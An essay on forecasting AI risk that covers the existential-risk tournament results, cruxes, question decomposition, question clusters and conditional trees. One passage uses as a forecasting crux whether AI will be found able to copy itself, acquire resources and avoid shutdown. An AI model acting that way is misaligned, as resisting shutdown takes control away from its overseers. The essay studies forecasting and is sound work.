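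Even the experts' move may have had little to do with the superforecasters' arguments. Karger pointed out that AI safety was getting more attention in the news, which may have reassured people. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A group's typical forecast can fall without anyone changing their mind if some of the most worried people leave. Karger agreed that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes of mind, though he thought the people who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much.

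Some of the arguments were poor. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was only one philosopher's opinion. They kept arguing without making progress. In other discussions, people changed their forecasts after someone pointed out a fact they had forgotten.

Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. The debates had taken place in comment threads, and one participant recalled that he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by then. He had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous, and a single forecast about pandemics had taken him an hour and a half. Another participant had repeatedly wanted to set up a call.

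Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest instead that people looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

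The second finding also has a more innocent explanation. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where such worries are common, that he had mostly forgotten some smart people thought recent AI progress was hype. He was unprepared to argue with them. Someone in that position would overestimate other people's worry without trying to protect his own beliefs.

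It's also unclear how much these tiny probabilities mean. The institute asked several hundred members of the public the same question, and their median answer was a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, between the answers of the two groups of participants. When it showed the same people the probabilities of eight to ten rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million.

A short list of examples changed the answer by a factor of 600,000, compared with a factor of two for the experts after four months of argument. When Karger's team removed the smallest examples, it found that some people had just been picking the lowest number on the list. At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried giving examples to superforecasters or experts, who are probably more used to thinking about small probabilities. But the result is a reason not to read much into a move from 0.5%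 to 0.38%.

### Did the experts know enough about AI?

McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met in the tournament, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. If he was right, the superforecasters never heard the best case for worrying about AI. In *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quoted McCluskey and suspected that some of the "AI experts" might be people who made robot arms and had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction.

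McCluskey also complained that the organisers had asked everyone to concentrate on too many questions, at least 15 of the 59. He would have preferred to argue about a few important ones, such as how suddenly AI might go from human-level to superhuman. His main success, as he remembered it, was with a participant who thought it was a mystery how AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematical theory of causation. The man came to think that the problem might be solvable, but he probably had other doubts that they never got around to discussing.

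The organisers had several replies. McCluskey had met only a small fraction of the participants, as he said himself, and according to the tournament report, the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading companies and universities. About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history. Karger accepted that "expert" is a vague term and that the participants were whoever was willing to spend four months on the project. But he objected that critics can always say participants should have known more or thought for longer, and he believed this group had engaged more deeply than participants in any earlier study of the subject.

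None of this shows how many participants understood machine learning well. The sample was also unusual in other ways. A comment on the announcement quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts had stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

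Better knowledge of AI might have changed the superforecasters' minds less than the critics hoped. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that human-level AI would exist by 2070. Their median forecast of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure. On average they already expected AI to become very capable, though somewhat later than the experts did (2060 instead of 2046, by one definition). They were more confident than the experts that people would regulate AI, make it safe, or decline to use dangerous versions, and knowing how to train a language model gives no one special authority on those questions.

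### Who turned out to be more accurate?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. On AI, both groups had expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute reported how likely each group had thought the results that AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
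| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected AI to win the Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was about $65 million. A leak in 2023 put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million, and Karger expected both forecasts to prove too low.

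Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The experts' larger errors on climate technology help explain why they were ahead on AI but level overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

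The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but they were closer to the truth only on AI. They may have known something about AI that the superforecasters didn't. Or specialists may generally overestimate progress in the technology they study, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly. Four AI results, all driven by the same few years of better language models, aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

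The institute also compared people's forecasts with two rules that need no judgment. The first is to forecast no change, and the second is to extend the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

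This is less damning than it sounds, since many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But practice on these questions would have rewarded expecting little change, the habit Sempere warned about. Showing learners what the two rules would have scored on each question would help them see where their own thinking added anything.

The participants had some skill. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, so this suggests that part of their skill carried over to questions about technology and global risks, although they also spent much longer on their forecasts than the public did. Their skill didn't carry over well to AI benchmarks.

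The institute had hoped short-term results would help settle the argument about the long term. If the most accurate forecasters had all been worried about AI, or all relaxed about it, that would have been a reason to take their side. But short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on any of the long-term risks.

This doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasting. Nobody knows yet who is right about 2100, and 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which makes any correlation harder to see. But people on both sides of the extinction debate had made similar short-term forecasts, so the short-term results couldn't distinguish them. In the 2024 interview, before most of the results were in, Karger gave a reason to expect this. If AI progress is exponential, the start of the curve looks much like a flat line, and the two sides may disagree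 only about what comes later.

A designer who wants to teach people about AI's long-term effects therefore needs short-term questions that the two sides would answer differently.

### Searching for questions that would change people's minds

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of a larger question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give an example of a very good one in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Alice puts the chance that AI will cause extinction at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. They agree that extinction is 90% likely if AI makes the economy grow explosively by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. By 2030 they will know whether the growth happened, and they will then agree about extinction.

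In April and May 2023 the institute looked for real questions like this. It used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to understand each other and decide what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Some of these concerned participants had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

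This time the organizers tried to answer the critics. They limited the topic to AI and paid participants by the hour. The skeptics read a series of essays on why AI could be dangerous and questioned specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. A moderator joined most of the calls. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

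The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%.

Even these small changes had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one of the six mentioned something that sounds like a lesson from the project, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had made a typing error.

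Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the staff turned roughly 11 of the best into forecasting questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Four questions went on to a second round in which participants spent about an hour. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a yes by 2030 (one second-round question ran to 2070) and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated what each participant's forecast of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

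One of the best questions was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, but would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would be somewhat less worried if it didn't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

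Part of the reason is that people who are nearly certain must expect to stay nearly certain, however good the question is. For example, if someone thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance, a 10% chance of their estimate rising to 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. They can't also think there is a good chance of becoming much more worried.

The institute also asked about each question separately. If AI becomes able to copy itself, other alarming things will probably have happened too. Several such answers together might change people's minds much more than one would, or they might provide mostly the same information. Rosenberg and colleagues have no forecasts that would show which is true.

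Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their forecast at all if the US economy grew by more than 4% a year until 2030, if AI wrote published academic reviews and hit apps, or if the government required tests of AI systems before release. Ambiguous wording may explain a few of these failures. One question was whether researchers would demonstrate that AI systems seek power or resources as a step toward other goals, and one participant objected that the answer depended entirely on who judged the demonstrations.

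Surprising AI progress may not give people a reason to change sides either. One question was whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so both groups would be surprised if it happened. Yet the skeptics' forecast of catastrophe would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's would be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't.

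### Learning about AI, or about each other?

The participants learned about their opponents' views. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the lists mostly matched. The concerned participants knew that the skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought killing everyone would be very hard. The skeptics knew that the concerned group thought AI was advancing quickly and that nobody knew how to make it safe.

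A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics had said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The real disagreement may be over which of these is the better starting point, and people who spent 80 hours on the subject had apparently not noticed that the other side started from the opposite one.

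The two groups also agreed unexpectedly on some questions. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, such as the death of half the population, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. They differed most on timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450.

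This is valuable knowledge that a forecaster could use to predict the other side's answers much better, but it's less obvious that it makes anyone better at forecasting AI. The most informative short-term question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030, and for the concerned group it was whether well-known AI safety researchers would become less worried. Following people you trust is reasonable if they respond to good evidence, but both groups would then be waiting for others on their own side to change their minds first.

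To find out whether debating taught participants about AI, the organisers would need to compare the accuracy of participants' forecasts before and after, which is what the persuasiveness rule measures. Karger said too few people in the 2022 tournament answered the short-term questions at both the beginning and the end to measure how their forecasts changed, which he called a flaw. He said that in hindsight he would have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

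McCluskey's conversation about cause and effect, and the forecasts people changed when reminded of a fact, suggest that argument can sometimes teach people about the subject. In both cases, one person filled a specific gap in another's knowledge. This is more likely on a question such as next year's best benchmark score, where someone may not know about a recent result, than on human extinction, where the two sides know most of the same facts and disagree about what follows from them.

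An organiser could therefore try the persuasiveness rule on a dozen AI questions that resolve within a few months. Everyone would forecast before and after reading each other's explanations. The explanations that helped most would also be useful for teaching the next group.

The 2023 participants also recorded how much they would change their minds if the event in each question happened. Most of the questions resolve by the end of 2030. The institute could then ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and see whether they changed their minds as much as they had predicted.

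## Does it help to break a large AI question into smaller ones?

People who can't agree on a question as large as whether AI will cause extinction may do better with smaller questions. A forecaster can answer a question by splitting the estimate into parts and combining them with arithmetic. A question writer can replace a vague topic, such as AI's effect on office work, with a cluster of smaller questions. Only the second method changes which questions people answer, so evidence that one method works is weak evidence that the other does.

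### Splitting one estimate

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a startup's new chip will be used to train a leading AI model by 2029. The startup has to finish the design, find a factory that can make the chip, deliver it on time, sell enough of them to an AI company, and get the software working. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A forecaster who puts each step at 90% instead gets 59%, so an error of ten percentage points on every step nearly doubles the answer. With ten steps, the same error would more than triple it, from 11% to 35%.

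The calculation is right only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. For two steps, the rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). An AI company is much more likely to buy a chip that has arrived on time and works as promised, so a forecaster who ignores those conditions will set the probability of a sale too low.

The error can be large. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI agents carry out long chains of dependent software tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them separately. If its failures were independent, it would complete a chain of 20 about 35% of the time. It actually completed 72.7%. A model that can handle the early tasks in a chain can usually handle the later ones too. (The grading explains some of the gap, because a chain doesn't have to pass every check that the separate tasks do.)

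Multiplying can also give too high an answer if the forecaster is overconfident about each step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) looked at AI agents that state their confidence as they work. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps, but 0.36 to 0.53 for whole tasks once the confidences were multiplied. Overconfidence about the steps caused most of the overestimate, about ten times as much as connections between the steps did.

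A chain of steps also describes only one route to the outcome. A second startup might succeed where the first fails, which matters if the question is whether any new company's chip will train a leading model. If the second startup has an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (0.67 × 0.80), or 46%, compared with 33% for the first alone. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites three critics who argue that multiplying steps reliably underestimates the chance of an event.

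Listing more routes can cause the opposite error, a total that is too high. People tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge the ways it could happen one by one, an effect psychologists call "unpacking". Someone might give a 10% chance that an AI company's model will be stolen this year, but then give 5% to theft by a government, 4% to theft by an employee, 4% to theft by criminals and 3% to theft by anyone else, which adds up to 16%. Neither total is necessarily right, but the mismatch is a reason to think again.

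### Does splitting make forecasts more accurate?

The best-known experiment tested estimates of quantities rather than probabilities. For *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. The table shows the typical factor by which their estimates were off, where a factor of 2 means twice or half the correct answer.

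| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown a year worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Athletic shoes made a year, in pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Men's pants made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
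| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question improved estimates for five of the six very large numbers, though only three of those improvements were statistically significant. The median improvement for large numbers was about fourfold if we divide one error factor by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe it as about 20-fold because they subtracted one error factor from the other.

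For three of the four smaller numbers, splitting made the estimates worse. The breakdown for Argentine immigrants included the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two, and people disagreed as much about each part as about the answer. Splitting can only help if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Errors in the same direction also compound when the parts are multiplied, so two parts that are each 20% too high give a result that is 44% too high.

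MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting a question only when the quantity is both very large and very uncertain. They also recommend first checking with about 20 people whether they agree more about the parts than about the whole. The computing power used to train the largest AI model seems a good candidate. Few people can intuitively estimate a 27-digit number, but they can look up how many chips a company has and how fast each one is. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, would do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations. A benchmark score is a less obvious candidate because it can only be between 0 and 100%.

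The participants were recalling facts, though, and forecasters can look facts up. They also didn't have to break the questions down themselves. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989) pointed out in *Creating algorithms as an aid to judgment* that experimenters had usually supplied the breakdown, which leaves untested a skill that forecasters need.

Splitting a question doesn't seem to reduce overconfidence much. MacGregor and Armstrong's participants expected 39% of their direct estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. For split estimates, they expected 33% and got 9%. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, programming students estimated how long their own projects would take. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of their forecasts, whether or not they had split the project into subtasks.

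There is even less evidence about multiplying probabilities. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review that found few comparisons with a control group. The successes listed in the review mostly involved splitting a series of past numbers into parts such as a trend and a seasonal pattern. The post suggests an experiment in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, sometimes splitting it and sometimes not. Together they could make 70 forecasts in less than six hours.

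### Tests with AI forecasters

Recent tests have mostly used AI systems, which can answer hundreds of questions cheaply. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 questions. Asking a model to break the event into parts made its Brier score 0.007 worse than a plain request did, and asking for a rough calculation from parts made it 0.008 worse. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

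A more thorough version did better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the original question. The subquestions improved Gemini's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, and Gemini scored better with them in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions.

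The improvement came from better calibration, but the split forecasts were slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't. They also used extra research, done two days later, so the subquestions themselves may not have caused the improvement.

Extra work can improve a forecast even without subquestions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method for reconciling an AI system's forecasts on related questions. When the system instead made ten separate attempts at the same question, its Brier score still improved from 0.152 to 0.138. A fair test of splitting a question would therefore compare it with spending the same amount of work on the whole question.

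Forecasters may also choose the wrong parts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had AI systems repeatedly forecast 15 Metaculus events and 59 college basketball games, then looked for the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. The questions that models listed in advance matched those points of disagreement less often than random shuffling would. Before one game, a model listed free throws as a key issue, but its forecasts disagreed about, among other things, how often a team had forced turnovers in an earlier game. A factor can matter even if every forecast agrees about it, and people may be better at this than the models were. Still, it seems sensible to do some research before choosing the parts.

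Splitting a question may be most useful as a check on a direct forecast. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes an AI system that forecasts a question directly, then calculates another forecast from four parts. When the two differ a lot, the reason is often that the calculation left out a connection between the parts. A human forecaster could make the same comparison and look for the reason before choosing a final number.

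### Replacing a topic with a cluster

Some topics are too vague for calculation because nobody has said what would count as an answer. One is the "4th Industrial Revolution", the AI scenario behind the question cluster on office job losses that Karger and colleagues describe. In 2015, experts nominated three early warning signs of it, using Tetlock's two criteria that the signs be strongly linked to the outcome and overlap little with each other.

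A standard formula shows why overlap matters. If k signs each have a correlation of r with the outcome and ρ with each other, their average has a correlation with the outcome of

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If three signs each have a correlation of 0.4 with later job losses and are uncorrelated with each other, their average has a correlation of 0.69 with the losses. If the signs instead have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the figure is 0.41, hardly better than one sign alone.

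The two criteria also conflict, because two signs that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. A designer therefore has to accept some overlap but can limit it. Scores on three coding benchmarks would be a poor cluster for the future of office work. A benchmark of office tasks, the number of job advertisements for accountants, and companies' spending on AI services would be better, because AI could become good at accounting long before firms stopped hiring accountants.

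### The Future Indices project

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a version of Tetlock's idea on its forecasting platform, Foretell. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) starts with three scenarios for 2025. US-China tensions rise while the AI industry booms, tensions rise while the industry declines, or tensions fall while the industry booms.

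Page and colleagues broke each scenario into trends that would lead up to it, such as rising US–China tensions, and chose measurable quantities for each trend. Forecasters saw the past values and predicted future ones. The researchers then compared the crowd's forecast with a projection of the historical trend, and divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95% range to get a "trend departure". For US–China trade in 2021, the crowd's forecast was $142 billion below the projection and the range was $156 billion wide, so the trend departure was 0.9.

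The other three measures of tension were visas for Chinese nationals with exceptional abilities (1.1), unfavorable American opinion of China (0.5), and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace (0). The four measures average 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and airspace a tenth raises the average to 0.8. Page and colleagues didn't calculate a score for each scenario, because another round of averaging would have magnified any mistakes in their choice of measures and weights.

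The crowd did fairly well on the individual measures. In CSET's *Crowd Outperforms Projections from Historical Data in Early Results*, the crowd's average error on the 16 measures that had resolved was 0.34 on this scale, compared with about 0.56 for the projections. The crowd was more accurate on eight, less accurate on three and about equally accurate on five. The sample is small, and some questions stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters could have seen part of the answer.

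Two of the crowd's biggest misses were about the Pentagon's spending on AI. The crowd expected this spending to rise above the trend, but it fell below it. In the 2020 index, the expected rise counted as evidence for both of the scenarios with higher tensions. The world of 2025 looks closest to the scenario with higher tensions and an AI boom, so the index pointed in roughly the right direction, but partly for a wrong reason. It was also more likely to be right because it favored two of the three scenarios.

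In a follow-up, CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers about the future relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, and compared their forecasts with those of a crowd of nearly 400 forecasters. Optimists and pessimists differed significantly on three measures, including the revenue of big technology companies, and the crowd sided with the pessimists on all three. But nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger technology industry would improve the relationship, and none of the pessimists agreed. An index has to count a rise in that measure as either good or bad for the relationship, so it can't represent both views.

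Foretell later became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed. RAND keeps an archive of its 298 scored questions, which a designer could reuse for practice.

Metaculus has continued with a similar idea. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes how a workshop chose questions for an index of how ready the world will be for human-level AI in 2030. Participants imagined that such AI would arrive that year and named three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before it arrived. They argued about which questions overlapped and reduced the list to eight, then each participant distributed ten points among the eight. Two questions tied for the most points, one about a law requiring AI companies to follow safety policies, submit to audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list of AI incidents. The index combines forecasts on the questions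 into a number between −100 and 100.

People who forecast on this index can learn whether they were right about the law or the list, but not whether the weights were right, because no later measurement of "readiness" will settle that.

### What clusters cost

A cluster takes more work than a single question. Bosse and colleagues found that resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI, so a cluster of 20 would take more than four hours. AI can now do much of the writing and resolving, which makes large clusters more practical. AI does less to relieve the boredom Sempere warned of, since forecasters must still answer all the similar questions.

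A sign can also stop tracking the outcome it was chosen to indicate. By far the largest trend departure in *Future Indices* was 5.2, for software jobs that allowed remote work. Page and colleagues had chosen remote work as a sign of a global, booming AI industry with lower US–China tensions. But by October 2020, when they were writing, the pandemic had sent office workers home regardless of AI or US–China relations.

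New technology can also weaken the link between the smaller questions and the large one. Sempere points out that someone may design a menu and a way of eating that suit machines, rather than automate a restaurant's existing jobs one by one, much as portable music players gave people a new way to listen without automating concert halls. A cluster of questions about how many of today's restaurant tasks machines could do might not capture that change. Organisers need to review their signs from time to time, but if they replace too many, they can no longer compare forecasts across years.

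### Parts that turn up again

For teaching, the best reason to split questions may be that some parts recur in other questions. Questions about benchmarks, company rankings and revenue all depend partly on whether a new model will come out before the deadline. The number of chips a company can buy affects training runs, electricity use and chipmakers' sales.

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the chance that any model will score above 80% on a benchmark by the end of the year. She thinks there is a 70% chance that a new model will come out and someone will test it in time. She gives a 60% chance of a score above 80% if that happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Her forecast is (0.70 × 0.60) + (0.30 × 0.10), or 45%.

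If the answer is no, a forecaster who had written down only 45% would learn little. One who had also estimated each part can see whether the model was late, nobody tested it, or it did worse than she expected, much as Steinhardt found the gaps in his itemised MATH forecast. If the organiser asks about the release date separately, she also gets a score for that part and can use what she learned the next time a forecast depends on a release date.

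Bosse and colleagues also noticed that when a large institution announced that it intended to do something, questions about whether it would happen within three months almost always resolved no. A learner who had seen this pattern with European regulations might apply it when a government promises a new AI agency.

None of these experiments had people practise on recurring parts and then tested them on new questions. The nearest evidence is a survey of people who built AI forecasters for a tournament in late 2025, reported in Metaculus's review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). About a third of the winners' systems looked up similar questions that had already resolved, and none of the other systems did. The winners' systems also did more work on each question, so reusing old answers may not be why they won.

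Learners would also have to keep their estimates for each part up to date. Someone who learned in 2023 how long companies usually wait between model releases would be using the wrong number in 2026, although knowing to check the latest release dates would still help.

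## How do conditional trees find informative questions?

A question cluster is a list of events worth watching. A conditional tree also records how much each event would change a forecast of a later outcome, so its users can compare questions and drop the ones that matter least.

### A small tree

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the US government will take over a leading AI company by the end of 2035. Call this outcome U. She thinks of an earlier event that would affect her answer, a law passed by the end of 2028 that lets the government halt the training of dangerous AI models. Call that C. She then makes three forecasts:

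1. The law has a 20% chance of passing.
2. If it passes, a takeover has a 30% chance.
3. If it doesn't pass, a takeover has a 5% chance.

Together these imply an overall forecast of (0.20 × 0.30) + (0.80 × 0.05), or 10%. When she learns what happened to the law, her forecast will rise by 20 percentage points or fall by 5. The average size of the change is (0.20 × 20) + (0.80 × 5) = 8 points.

A more dramatic event can make a much worse question. Say there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that by 2028 the president will announce a plan to nationalize the whole AI industry, and that the announcement would raise her forecast from 10% to 90%. If there is no announcement, her forecast will slip to 9.92%. The average change is only 0.16 points, because the announcement almost certainly won't happen and her forecast will then barely move.

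In both examples, the possible rise and the possible fall contribute equally to the average (4 points each for the law, 0.08 each for the plan). They must, because someone who expects to be more worried next year should already be more worried now.

Larger trees have several layers, and the forecaster estimates the probability of each event given the outcomes of the events before it. Two yes-or-no events lead to four possible scenarios and four events lead to sixteen, so the work grows quickly with more events.

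### Value of information

The average change in percentage points is easy to understand, but it treats a rise from 1% to 6% the same as a rise from 50% to 55%. The Forecasting Research Institute prefers a measure based on the log score, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conditional Trees*. If a forecaster moves from an old probability p to a new one q, the size of the update is

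D(q, p) = q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the improvement in log score that someone who now believes q expects from saying q instead of p. The value of information (VOI) is the average size of the update, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

For the law, this comes to (0.20 × 0.222) + (0.80 × 0.024), or 0.064 bits, where one bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss. For the nationalization plan, it is 0.0025 bits. The law is still the better question by a factor of 25, but the factor was 50 when measured by average change in percentage points. It is smaller here because the log score gives more weight to a small chance of becoming nearly sure.

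The best possible question would be U itself. Learning its answer would remove all of the forecaster's uncertainty, which is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 10%, that is 0.469 bits. Dividing a question's VOI by this number gives its percentage of the maximum, the share of her uncertainty about U that she expects the answer to remove. The law scores 13.6% and the plan 0.5%. (The percentage is the same whatever base of logarithm people use.)

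The percentage lets us compare people who start from very different forecasts. Someone who gives U a 0.1% chance has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so every question would score close to zero in bits. A question can still score a high percentage if most of the small risk they see depends on it.

### The Evidence Ratio

Karger and colleagues had proposed a different measure in 2022. They wanted questions that separate optimistic forecasts from pessimistic ones and also bring forecasters closer together once they know the answer. Their Evidence Ratio divides the gap between the two average forecasts by the typical disagreement within each branch:

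|mean P(U given C) − mean P(U given not C)| / (ε + average of the two standard deviations)

The ε is a small number that prevents division by zero when everyone agrees.

Karger and colleagues drew an illustrative tree that starts with whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. In the tree, the chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in a year by 2045 is 45% if AI reaches that score and 10% if it doesn't. They gave no standard deviations, but if these were 20 points among the forecasts that assume a high score and 8 points among the others, the Evidence Ratio would be the 35-point gap divided by the average standard deviation of 14, or 2.5. If forecasters disagreed twice as much, it would be 1.25.

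For contrast, a second tree starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series. The chance of explosive growth is 15% either way, so the gap and the ratio are both zero.

The ratio has one serious weakness: it leaves out P(C). The 1-in-1,000 nationalization plan produces an 80-point gap, so with the same spread of 14 its ratio would be 5.7, well above that of the APPS question. Karger and colleagues knew that rare events make poor questions. They pointed out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would be very informative about the danger of nuclear extinction but is very unlikely, and advised teams to look for events that are both likely enough and alarming enough. VOI builds that advice into the score. But VOI is calculated from one person's beliefs at a time, so it doesn't reward a question for bringing people closer to agreement.

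### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tried the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, most of whom were very worried, and three superforecasters, who were not, for about an hour each. The interviewer asked for the person's forecast of extinction, then for events by about 2030 that were at least 10% likely and would change that forecast a lot. The person picked the best event, described it in more detail, and said what their new forecast would be if it happened. The person then repeated these steps for one or two later dates. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

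The experts understood conditional trees after about ten minutes, but they kept suggesting dramatic events that were very unlikely. The interviewers had planned on 2030, 2050 and 2070, which made little sense to experts who expected the outcome to be settled sooner. The interviewers also realized later that they should have asked how likely each chosen event was, because calculating the value of information (VOI) requires that probability.

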